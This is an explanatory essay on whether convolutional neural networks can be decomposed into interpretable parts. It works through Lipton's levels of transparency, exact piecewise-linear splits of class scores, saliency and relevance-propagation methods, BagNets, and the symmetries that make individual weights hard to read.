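# Can convolutional neural networks be decomposed, and does analysing their features make them transparent?

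## What decomposability means and how a convolutional network is built

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns a grid of numbers, usually an image, into an output such as a label. In layer after layer, it applies small blocks of numbers at every position of the grid. Engineers choose the order of the operations. An automatic training procedure then sets the numbers in these blocks, adjusting them over many labelled examples until the outputs match the labels reasonably well. Anyone who has the finished program's file can read every number in it and record every intermediate result, but people still call such networks black boxes. In *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019) use the term to mean that one can observe the activity inside the network and still not understand what is going on.

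An obvious way to try to understand a convolutional network is to take it apart and study the pieces. On one view, the network can be decomposed by its inputs and by its computations, but not by its parameters, the numbers set during training. If that is right, it matters whether studying the network's features, the things it has learned to respond to, can compensate for that limit and make the network more transparent. The answer depends heavily on what "decomposed" means.

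### Three levels of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine-learning papers called their models interpretable without settling what the word meant. He sorted the meanings he found into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how a model works, and it can apply to the whole model, its parts, or the training algorithm. Post-hoc explanation means extracting useful information from a trained model, often without learning how it works.

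Transparency at the level of the whole model is called simulatability. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Whether a model meets this standard depends more on its size than on its type, and Lipton accepts that a large decision tree can therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network. Image classifiers of practical size clearly fail. CaffeNet, which Kuwajima and colleagues studied, takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, so its input alone consists of 154,587 numbers.

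*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post for AI-alignment readers, objects that simulatability rules out any algorithm that outperforms people, since a person who could simulate it would perform equally well. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that picks moves by sampling many possible continuations. Researchers understand this method well, but nobody can run it in their head. The post proposes a looser test in which a person studies the algorithm for a few hours, gives up the material, and then has to be able, in principle, to run it with pen and blank paper. Tree search passes, but a typical neural network still fails because the person cannot memorise the weight matrices and has found no rule in them to remember instead. This test seems closer to what people want from transparency, since the person has to understand the algorithm but doesn't need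 the stamina to run it in full.

Decomposability concerns the parts of a model. Lipton's condition is that each input, parameter and calculation can be explained intuitively. A node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might express how strongly a variable is associated with the outcome. Because the condition applies to each part, a model with readable inputs but unreadable parameters is not decomposable. The split verdict on convolutional networks therefore means that they fail Lipton's condition, and it shows which parts fail.

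Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, one can describe the shape of the error surface and prove that training converges to a unique solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem. This level is largely independent of the other two, because someone could understand a finished network completely without knowing why training produced it. Lipton remarks that humans are not transparent at any of the three levels.

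Lipton's list of post-hoc methods includes verbal explanations, maps of the pixels that most affect one prediction, similar examples from the data, and visualisations of what a network has learned. His example of the last is the work of Mordvintsev and colleagues (2015), who altered an image step by step to strengthen the response of chosen nodes inside a classifier and saw dog faces appear all over the picture. This classification places feature analysis outside transparency. But Lipton adds that the division is not absolute, and he counts attempts to work out what parameters mean as transparency even when they come after training. Feature analysis would then count as transparency if it explains how the network works, but not if it only produces a suggestive picture.

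### Two cautions about parts

Decomposability requires each input to be individually interpretable. A linear model with heavily engineered or anonymous variables fails this requirement even if its arithmetic is simple, because a weight explains very little when nobody can say what its variable represents.

The other caution is about weights, and it applies even to the simplest models. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk, which may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes variables for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

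In an invented example of this, 80 of 100 old people and 20 of 100 young people are vaccinated. Among the old, 20% of the vaccinated and 30% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 5% and 10%. Vaccinated people catch flu less often in each group, but more often overall (17 of 100, against 14 of 100 unvaccinated people), because most of them are old. A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination status alone gives vaccination a weight of +0.03. Adding a variable for old age changes that weight to −0.075.

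Both weights are valid. Each is the best fit given the other variables in the model, so nobody can interpret it alone. Explaining "each parameter" is hard in a convolutional network because each weight is one of a great many and, beyond the first layer, multiplies quantities that are themselves learned.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is the sequence of calculations that turns an image into a prediction. The network receives a colour image as three numbers per pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue.

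The first operation is convolution with a kernel (or filter), a small block of weights. A simple example is a three-by-three kernel in which every row is −1, 0, 1, applied to a greyscale image. The network lays the kernel over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, and adds the nine products. If the left column of the patch has brightness 0.1 and the right column 0.9, the sum is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. The sum is −2.4 if the two columns are swapped, and 0 if the patch has even brightness. This kernel therefore responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the right.

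The network applies the same nine weights at every position, so they are called "shared weights". *Conv Nets* (2014), an introductory essay, describes this as using many identical copies of the same neuron, which allows a large computation with fairly few parameters. On a colour image, a three-by-three kernel spans all three colour planes, so it has 27 weights, plus a constant called the bias. Applying the kernel at every position of a 227-by-227 image, padded at the border, produces 51,529 results from those 28 parameters. The grid of results from one kernel is called a channel, or feature map.

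Next comes the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. The 2.4 survives and the −2.4 becomes 0. Without some such step, a stack of convolutions would amount to one big weighted sum of pixels. Kernel and ReLU together give

$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c,u,v} W_{k,c,u,v}\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

where $k$ picks out the kernel, $c$ the incoming channel, $(i,j)$ the position, and $(u,v)$ the offset within the kernel. The weights $W$ and biases $b$ are parameters, and they stay the same for every image. The values $x$ and $a$ are activations, which the network computes afresh for each one.

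Pooling then shrinks the grid. Max pooling might replace each two-by-two block with its largest value, so that a block of 2.4, 0, 0.3 and 1.1 becomes 2.4. The smaller grid still shows roughly where an edge is, but its exact position is lost.

The next layer repeats this process on channels instead of pixels. If it receives 256 channels, a single three-by-three kernel has 2,304 weights, each setting how much one channel at one offset adds to or subtracts from the result. Each value also depends on a larger patch of the original image, called its receptive field. After two three-by-three convolutions this patch is five by five pixels, and pooling makes it grow faster.

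The network turns its last set of channels into a list of numbers and uses them to compute a score for each class. In the simplest arrangement, each class score is one more weighted sum of activations plus a constant. A function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

None of these operations is hard to follow. *Inside a convolutional network*, a university teaching demonstration, passes one image through two rounds of convolution, activation and pooling and displays every intermediate result. Its filters are written by hand so that students can see what each one responds to. A trained network does the same arithmetic with filters learned during training.

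Much of the research on features has used one trained network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Researchers at Google built it in 2014 to sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its blocks apply kernels of several sizes side by side and stack the resulting channels, but they are made of the components described above. It probably became popular partly because it was easy to get. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) mentions GoogLeNet and CaffeNet as fully trained models that anyone can download. InceptionV1 is small and old by 2026 standards, and findings about it apply primarily to image classifiers of its generation.

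### Units and features

A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction across several units, responds to. A unit is one channel treated as a single detector. Kuwajima and colleagues treated channels this way in the last convolutional layer of CaffeNet, which has 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid, for 43,264 activations in all. They reduced each channel to the maximum over its grid, which discards all information about where in the image something was. The resulting numbers are also on different scales, with a most common activation of 0 on channel 94 and 38 on channel 22. Because a value that is ordinary for one channel can be remarkable for another, they normalised each channel by its own mean before comparing them.

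Channels corresponded less neatly to things people can name. Channels 226 and 230 both responded to fur, but one also responded to rubber tyres and the other to fine cell patterns. Kuwajima and colleagues concluded that channels and visual attributes have a many-to-many relation. Both channels look like polysemantic units, which are units that respond to several unrelated things.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions in the space of activations. Two units give a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions but can hold three at 120 degrees to each other. If one feature is present at strength 1, the activation projects to 1 on that feature's direction and to −0.5 on each of the other two, which a ReLU sets to zero. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. The AI company Anthropic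 built a toy model of superposition, which Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, summarises as compressing many rarely active variables into a space of few dimensions and reading them out again. If trained networks do something similar, individual channels are the wrong place to look for features, though they are the most convenient.

### Parts one can isolate and parts that mean something

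A network can be decomposable in two senses, and the split verdict depends on both. In the first sense, its parts are separable, so that one can isolate them exactly in the arithmetic. In the second, which Lipton's definition requires, each part has a meaning that a person can understand.

A neural network is easy to separate into simple parts. The blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn't excuse* (2021) points out that a node is only a linear regression wrapped in a nonlinear function, then asks whether thinking at that level helps us understand the much more complex behaviour of the whole. An analysis by Kuwajima and colleagues illustrates the problem. For a picture of a cassette player, it identified channels 196 and 171 as contributing to the prediction, but the human labels for those channels were "rubber tires" and "rounded". Kuwajima and colleagues suggest that the channels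 may represent the machine's two loudspeakers. This is plausible, but isolating the channels did not establish whether they do.

The inputs of an image classifier are reasonably decomposable in both senses. Pixels are separate numbers, and each clearly represents the colour at a point, even though a lone pixel means very little. Lipton counts this in favour of deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs. A linear model often needs heavily hand-engineered variables to reach comparable accuracy, and so loses decomposability.

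The two senses begin to differ when applied to computations. Every operation is separable, and one can even split a class score exactly into the contributions that produced it. Every type of operation is also easy to explain. ReLU, for example, keeps the positive part of its input. But explaining ReLU in general doesn't explain what channel 226 computes in CaffeNet, and whether the network classifies a picture as a dog depends on such particular calculations.

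Parameters can also be separated, since one can list them or sort them by kernel, but they have no evident division into parts that each have their own function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) starts from the same difficulty in a different kind of network, where the parameters together form a single vector with no obvious decomposition.

The conclusion that a convolutional network's computations can be decomposed but its parameters cannot holds only if we require the computations to be separable and the parameters to be meaningful. If decomposing means isolating parts, the network's inputs, computations and parameters can all be decomposed. If it means finding parts that have a meaning, the inputs can be decomposed, and probably either both the computations and the parameters can be or neither can, because a particular calculation in a convolutional layer is a set of weights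 applied to a set of activations.

There is a further notion in the literature that resembles the second sense and differs from it. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, distinguish structural decomposition, which divides a model along architectural lines, from semantic decomposition, which preserves its behaviour. By "semantic" they mean where the classifier draws its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the label. On their definition a network decomposes if one can replace it with several component predictors that satisfy two requirements:

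- Near the boundary (within a distance $\tau$), the combined components disagree with the original on no more than a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
- The components overlap by less than a set threshold, and each is appreciably smaller than the original network.

The second requirement is needed because a copy of the whole network would satisfy the first. Lee and colleagues test near the boundary because two models with similar average accuracy can have quite different boundaries. They report that language models largely met the criterion and vision models frequently violated it. This is evidence against easy modularity in image classifiers, but it bears only indirectly on Lipton's condition, because a component could reproduce the boundary and still mean nothing to the person inspecting it.

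### A survey that fails convolutional networks on every level

In December 2019, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues completed *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 publications that rates families of models on simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Linear regression, decision trees and several other families can satisfy all three if they are small enough and their variables are readable. The survey marks convolutional networks as failing all three, along with tree ensembles, support vector machines and the other neural networks in its table. For convolutional networks it prescribes post-hoc analysis, usually by visualisation or by estimating which inputs were relevant.

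This conflicts less than it seems to with the split verdict, which gives convolutional networks credit for inputs and computations. The table has one cell for decomposability, with no separate marks for inputs, computations and parameters, so a failure on parameters alone would be enough for the cross. The table explains what each level would require for the families that pass, but it gives no reasons for its crosses.

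Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take the three levels from Lipton but change their definitions. They nest the levels, so that a decomposable model must already be algorithmically transparent. They also shift the meaning of algorithmic transparency from the behaviour of the training procedure towards the user's ability to follow how the model gets from input to output. Yet they still cite the opaque error surface of deep networks as a reason to deny that these networks are algorithmically transparent. Because of the nesting, a deep network then fails decomposability regardless of what its kernels are like. In Lipton's version the levels are separate, and a badly understood training process does not count against the parts of the finished model.

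They also require that a person be able to understand every part without additional tools. This condition is decisive for the value of studying features, because synthesising images that strongly activate a channel, or collecting photographs that do, involves an additional tool. Under the survey's definition, no discovery made that way could change the cross to a pass, however accurate the resulting account of the kernels. Lipton's definition requires an intuitive explanation of each part but doesn't specify how anyone must arrive at it.

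## The mathematics of splitting a prediction by operations and by inputs

Lipton's condition requires parts that a person can explain. Arithmetic alone cannot provide explanations, but it can break down a prediction more fully than the phrase "black box" implies. For any one image, simple algebra splits a class score exactly, either into the operations that produced it or into one contribution per pixel. However, the split by pixels changes from image to image, and the same score can be divided exactly in several ways.

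### Cutting the network between layers

A network with $L$ layers is a composition of functions,

$$f = f_L \circ f_{L-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_1,$$

which means that $f_1$ acts on the image, $f_2$ acts on the result, and so on. If $a_0$ is the image $x$, then $a_l = f_l(a_{l-1})$ is the output of layer $l$, and $a_L$ is the prediction. Each $f_l$ is a known operation with fixed weights, so a computer that runs the network has to work out every $a_l$ on the way to the answer. Reading off an intermediate result only requires saving it.

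Nothing passes from the early layers to the late ones except through these results. Feeding a saved $a_l$ into the remaining layers therefore reproduces the prediction exactly:

$$f(x) = (f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_{l+1})(a_l).$$

Networks with parallel branches, such as GoogLeNet, fit the same scheme if each block of branches is treated as a single layer. The formula does not determine where one layer ends and the next begins, so a convolution and the ReLU after it can count as one layer or two.

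### Which pixels can affect an activation

The layout of a network also determines which pixels an activation could possibly depend on. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a rule that works backwards from the output. Let $k_l$ be the width of the kernel in layer $l$ and $s_l$ its stride, the number of positions it moves between one application and the next. If one final activation depends on $r_l$ neighbouring values in the output of layer $l$, then it depends on

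$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

values in the output of the layer before. The recursion starts from $r_L = 1$ and ends at $r_0$, the width of the receptive field in pixels.

Suppose a network applies a three-by-three convolution, then two-by-two pooling with stride 2, then another three-by-three convolution. Counting back from one final activation, we get widths of 1, then 3, then 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 + 2 = 8. Each final activation therefore depends on an eight-by-eight patch of pixels, and no change outside that patch can alter it. This holds for every image, and it is one of the few facts about a particular activation that anyone can establish without looking at the weights.

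The recursion is less informative about large networks because their receptive fields are so wide. Araujo and colleagues calculated receptive fields of 212 pixels for VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, two widely used image classifiers whose input is usually 224 pixels wide. For Inception-ResNet-v2, they calculated 3,039. In the more recent networks on their list, the field usually covers the whole image, so the recursion doesn't rule out any pixels.

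Pixels near the centre of the receptive field influence the activation more than those at the edge, because they have more routes to it through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence has a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that the effective receptive field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one.

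### One weighted sum for each image

For a given image, each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. The activation pattern is the list of units that are on. Once this pattern is fixed, nothing nonlinear is left, so the network computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write this out for any number of layers. With one hidden layer it is

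$$f(x) = W_2 \Sigma_x (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = \underbrace{W_2 \Sigma_x W_1}_{W_x}\, x + \underbrace{W_2 \Sigma_x b_1 + b_2}_{b_x}.$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A convolution is a special case of $W_1$ whose rows contain the kernel's weights at successive positions and zeros elsewhere. The derivation also covers average pooling, which is already linear, and max pooling, where the pattern must include which value was largest. It does not cover the final softmax, so the split applies to a class score and not to the network's output probability.

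For example, one small network takes as input a row of four pixels with brightness 1, 3, 2 and 0. It has two kernels, each two pixels wide. The kernel (−1, 1) subtracts the left pixel from the right one, so it responds where brightness rises from left to right, and (1, −1) responds where brightness falls. After the ReLU, sum pooling adds up each kernel's results, and the output layer multiplies the two sums by 2 and 1.

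| Neighbouring pixels | Kernel (−1, 1) | After ReLU | Kernel (1, −1) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | | 2 | | 3 |

The score is 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. That is already an exact split by operations, with 4 coming from the rising kernel and 3 from the falling one. To split the score by pixels, write out the three results that survived the ReLU:

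$$2(x_2 - x_1) + (x_2 - x_3) + (x_3 - x_4) = -2x_1 + 3x_2 + 0x_3 - x_4.$$

Putting in the pixel values gives −2 + 9 + 0 − 0 = 7. The third term is zero because its coefficient is 0. The third pixel is the darker side of one fall and the brighter side of the next, and the two effects cancel. The fourth term is zero because the fourth pixel has a brightness of 0, although its coefficient is −1.

Now change the third pixel from 2 to 4. The second and third pixels used to form a fall and now form a rise, so a different set of units is on. The rises add up to 3 and the falls to 4, and the score is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. The formula has become

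$$-2x_1 + 0x_2 + 3x_3 - x_4.$$

The third pixel's coefficient rose from 0 to 3, and the second pixel's fell from 3 to 0. Someone using the first formula would have predicted that the score stays at 7. That prediction is right while the third pixel is between 0 and 3, but beyond 3 each extra unit of brightness adds 3 to the score.

This network has no biases, so $b_x$ is zero. If every kernel had a bias of −0.5, differences smaller than half a unit would produce no output. For the original row, the pixel contributions would still add up to 7, the constant would be −2, and the score would be 5. For the altered row, the constant would be −2.5, because different units are on. So the constant $b_x$ also varies between activation patterns.

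### How far one formula reaches

The first formula is correct for every row in which the second pixel is brighter than both its neighbours and the third is brighter than the fourth. Hein and colleagues show that, in general, each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities form a region with flat sides, and one formula applies throughout that region.

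In the small network, each of the three neighbouring pairs can rise or fall, which makes eight regions and eight formulas. *CaffeNet*'s last convolutional layer alone has 43,264 activations, which in principle allow $2^{43,264}$ combinations of on and off, although real images can produce only a tiny share of them. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) describes the number of patterns as growing exponentially with the number of neurons and layers. A complete list of formulas would describe the network exactly but would be too long for anyone to read.

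The formula for a region is more useful when many images fall into that region. *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2020) examined how images group together in three small networks without convolutions, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Images were grouped if they had the same activation pattern in the last hidden layer, and earlier layers were compared only when a group contained images with different predicted labels. Even with this lenient matching, the average group held between three and five images. A few groups were very large, with up to 2,000 images, while most misclassified images were alone in their groups. The formula for an image that is alone in its group is accurate for that image but almost useless for understanding any other image in the collection.

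*REALM* (2026) merges the regions into a small number of regimes, within each of which the network is approximately linear. The resulting description is short enough to use, but it is no longer exact.

The exact form is still useful for proofs. Hein and colleagues used it to show that an input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region and stays there. The class scores then grow linearly with the multiplier, and under a mild condition on the weights the softmax confidence in one class approaches 100%. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. But it does describe how these networks behave, and proving it did not require knowing what any unit responds to.

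### Sensitivity and contribution

The formula $f(x) = W_x x + b_x$ gives two possible measures of a pixel's importance. The first is the pixel's coefficient, which shows how much a slight change in the pixel affects the score. The second is the coefficient times the pixel's value, which is the pixel's contribution to the score. In the small network, the fourth pixel has a nonzero coefficient but a value of zero, so it has some importance by the first measure and none by the second.

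The second measure also depends on where the brightness scale begins. Adding 1 to all four pixels doesn't change the differences between them, so the picture's edges and the score stay the same. But the contributions change from −2, 9, 0, 0 to −4, 12, 0, −1.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that a saliency map, a picture that assigns one number to each input, cannot in general resolve the conflict between the two measures. They wanted such a map to be complete, meaning that one can recover the score from the map and the image. They also wanted it to stay the same for all images in one region, since the network applies the same formula to all of them. No method can guarantee both, roughly because a linear formula for $D$ inputs has $D$ coefficients and a constant, which is one more number than the map contains. The four-pixel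 network avoids this problem only because it has no biases.

Their example uses integrated gradients, a popular method that satisfies completeness by averaging the coefficients along a straight line from a reference image to the actual one. They applied it to a function of two inputs that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the method gives the two inputs shares of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), so the first seems more important. At (1.5, 1.5) the shares are 2.5 and 3.5, so the second seems more important. Yet the formula $3x_1 + x_2$ applies at both points, so the output is three times as sensitive to the first input in each case.

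Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy was to keep more numbers. Their "full gradient" records the contribution of each bias in the network as well as the coefficient of each input, and together these recover the score exactly:

$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f(x;b)^{\top} x + \nabla_b f(x;b)^{\top} b.$$

The bias terms belong to particular units, so they give some idea of how much groups of pixels matter. To display them, Srinivas and Fleuret rescale the terms, usually discard their signs and add them up into a single map, which is only an approximation.

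### Deep Taylor decomposition and the choice of a rule

Another family of methods divides the score layer by layer. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, start from a conservation rule. If $R_p(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$, the relevances have to add up to the score:

$$f(x) = \sum_p R_p(x).$$

Montavon and colleagues also want every relevance to be zero or positive. They acknowledge that these requirements do not determine a unique split. Dividing the prediction equally among the pixels satisfies both, and so does assigning all of it to the first pixel.

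Their method narrows the choice with a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function's value at one point from its value and slope at another. It starts at the output, whose relevance is the score. For each unit, it looks for a root point, a nearby set of inputs at which the unit's relevance would be zero. Each input to the unit then receives relevance according to the difference between its actual value and its value at the root point, multiplied by the slope. The method repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

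Most units have many root points, and the rules use different ones. In the four-pixel network, the unit that responds to the rise from 1 to 3 would be at zero if the two pixels were equal. The $w^2$-rule uses the nearest such pair, (2, 2), which moves both pixels by one unit, so here it credits them equally. The $z^+$-rule holds the first pixel at 1 and lowers the second to 1, so the second pixel gets all the credit. Using (0, 0) instead credits each pixel with its coefficient times its value.

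| Way of dividing the score of 7 | First pixel (1) | Second pixel (3) | Third pixel (2) | Fourth pixel (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| All to the first pixel | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficient × value | −2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| $w^2$-rule | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $z^+$-rule | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Every row of the table adds up to 7, so conservation alone does not determine which row to use. Montavon and colleagues choose a rule by the range of values the inputs can take: the $w^2$-rule for unbounded inputs, the $z^+$-rule for non-negative inputs, and a third rule for pixels with a lowest and highest value. They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, where a network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor. The rule for bounded pixels produced somewhat blurred maps that covered the right digit well, whereas squared coefficients put much of the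 relevance on the empty border. This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the maps match what a person expects to see.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, concluded that there is no principled way to choose the root points. They proved that if the root points stay fixed when the input varies slightly, the method reduces to multiplying a coefficient by the distance from the root, which is roughly the simple method it was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, one can justify any division. They also quote later advice from the method's developers to ask the user what kind of explanation is most understandable. That may be sensible for a product, but it makes the division depend partly on the user.

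Sixt and Landgraf's other objection is that the root point may lie outside the input's region, in which case a Taylor expansion of this kind is not exact. They checked this on 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained three-layer network, and none of the four rules they tested always kept the root point in the input's region. For one of them, the γ-rule, only 38.7% of root points had the same coefficients as the input. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claimed guarantee, even though an untrained network is an odd test case. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because those have more regions.

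The same problem arises in the four-pixel network. The $z^+$-rule gives the second pixel 5 of the 7 points, but removing that pixel by changing it from 3 to 0 leaves the score at 7. The row becomes 1, 0, 2, 0, which has a rise of 2 and falls of 1 and 2. The score never drops below 4, whatever the pixel's brightness.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes relevance, which is how the output is shared among the inputs, from how the output would respond if the inputs changed. It also derives relevance propagation from an optimisation problem in which conservation is a constraint and each rule corresponds to a choice of reference. This gives the method a firmer basis than a set of heuristics, but someone still has to choose the reference.

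Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to justify an older procedure called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that in practice LRP conserves relevance except for the share that biases and small stabilising constants absorb. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that under some rules an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. Researchers have also randomised a network's later layers and found that some maps barely changed.

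### BagNets, where the score really is a sum over patches

Splitting a prediction by pixels is difficult because, in an ordinary network, the effect of one part of the image depends on what is in the others. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network in which distant parts cannot interact. They replaced most of ResNet-50's three-by-three kernels with one-by-one kernels, which keeps the receptive field of the last convolutional layer small. The resulting BagNet computes 2,048 features for each small patch, turns them into evidence for each class with a weighted sum, and averages the evidence over all patches to get the class score.

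This split needs no root point, and its form is the same for every activation pattern. Altering several parts of an image that are further apart than the width of a patch changes the score by exactly the sum of the changes each alteration would cause alone. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would therefore carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

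With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the BagNet's top five guesses included the right label for 80.5% of ImageNet images. This is about the level of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for this task in 2012. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%. BagNets were slower than a standard ResNet-50, processing about 155 images a second compared with 570.

Because the evidence belongs to particular patches, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches had produced a prediction. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people photograph the fish while holding it up. They identified book jackets mainly by the text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites. A BagNet and VGG-16 both classified one image labelled "cleaver" as "granny smith", and the patches with the most evidence for the apple showed the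 edges of green cucumber pieces.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to ordinary networks. Brendel and Bethge masked patches of an image one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, so it behaves rather like a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interactions. They also masked the 100 small squares that a heatmap ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence in its leading class fell. On VGG-16, masking the squares chosen by the 17-pixel BagNet's heatmaps lowered the average probability to 0.151, compared with 0.326 for a version of LRP computed on VGG-16 itself. Masking with the BagNet heatmaps also lowered confidence more than masking with LRP on the three deeper networks, although masking generally had less effect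 on those networks.

A map from the BagNet, a different but simpler network, was therefore a better guide to what mattered to VGG-16's prediction than dividing VGG-16's own score into contributions that sum to it. This suggests that adding up to the right total is a weak test of an explanation, although the BagNet does not explain how VGG-16 works.

BagNets also split a prediction additively only down to the level of the patch. A patch of 33 by 33 colour pixels consists of 3,267 numbers, and a deep convolutional network, with the usual difficulties of interpretation, turns them into evidence for "tench". The network is plausibly responding to fingers in the highest-scoring patches, but the sum over patches does not establish which property of those patches it uses.

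### Measuring the splits against Lipton's condition

Pixels meet Lipton's condition that inputs be individually interpretable, but a list of their contributions explains much less than one would hope. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle, which remains recognisable if any single pixel is missing but not if all the pixels of a wheel are. Each pixel is unimportant alone, and adding up these small amounts does not give the importance of the wheel.

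The four-pixel network passes the test for operations. Its score is twice the total rise in brightness plus the total fall, reading from left to right. This rule covers all eight regions and explains why the third pixel's coefficient jumped when that pixel overtook the second as the brightest in the row. The eight formulas are equally correct, but someone who had only those would have to notice the pattern.

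With a trained network, one usually has the equivalent of the formulas but not the sentence. A full list of the multiplications behind CaffeNet's channel 226 would not show what they are for, so those calculations fail Lipton's condition. Reading the kernels was enough to explain the four-pixel network, where each kernel has two weights and acts directly on brightness. A kernel with thousands of weights that act on learned channels is much harder to read.

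## Splitting the parameters: the obstacles and the methods tried

Even in the four-pixel network, whose kernels are easy to read, the individual weights are partly arbitrary, because infinitely many other sets of weights give the same score for every row of pixels.

### Different weights, same function

The rising kernel is (−1, 1), and the output layer multiplies its result by 2. Suppose someone multiplies the kernel by 10 and divides the output weight by 10. For the row 1, 3, 2, 0, the kernel now gives 20 instead of 2, the ReLU lets it through, and the output weight of 0.2 brings the contribution back to 4. This works for every image because, for any positive number $s$,

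$$\max(0,\, s z) = s\,\max(0,\, z).$$

If the kernel had a bias, one would have to multiply the bias by $s$ too. The factor $s$ can't be negative, because the ReLU would then keep the falls and discard the rises.

The order of the channels is also arbitrary. If the falling kernel comes first and the two output weights swap places, the score is the same. The 256 channels of CaffeNet's last convolutional layer have 256! possible orders, a number with 507 digits. The order matters little to someone studying one network, who can interpret a channel wherever it is in the list. But "channel 226" is only a label, and there is no reason to expect a similar detector at that number after retraining.

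Rescaling is the more serious problem because it makes the size of a single weight a poor measure of its importance. The product of the weights along a route from pixel to score is more informative. In the example, the kernel times its output weight is (−2, 2) at any scale.

Training does narrow the choice. Many training procedures use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If the rising kernel is scaled by $s$, its squared weights add up to $2s^2$ and its squared output weight is $4/s^2$. The total is smallest when these two terms are equal, which happens when $s$ is about 1.19. Weight decay would therefore push this network towards one version, but its weights would reflect the form of the penalty, and we wouldn't learn any more about brightness from them.

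### Kernels that one can look at

First-layer kernels are an exception to much of this. Their weights multiply the red, green and blue values of pixels, so one can display a kernel as a tiny colour picture of the pattern it responds to. Rescaling the kernel changes the picture's contrast but not the pattern.

A picture of the weights of a kernel in a later layer shows very little unless one knows what its input channels respond to. Suppose a second-layer kernel is three positions wide and receives two channels. Channel A responds to edges that are brighter on the right, and channel B to edges that are brighter on the left. The kernel has a weight of 1 on channel A at the left position, a weight of 1 on channel B at the right position, and zeros elsewhere. It detects a bright vertical bar, because brightness rises at the left side of such a bar and falls at the right. If the two channels'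 responses were swapped, the same six weights would detect a dark bar.

One can therefore read a network only from the first layer upwards, interpreting each layer's channels before the kernels that use them. This is the most direct way studying features could make the parameters meaningful, but mistakes in one layer carry over to the next. Reading a kernel with 256 incoming channels properly requires interpreting all 256. If one of those channels responds to both fur and rubber tyres, as channel 226 of CaffeNet does, a large weight on it could reflect the fur, the tyres or both.

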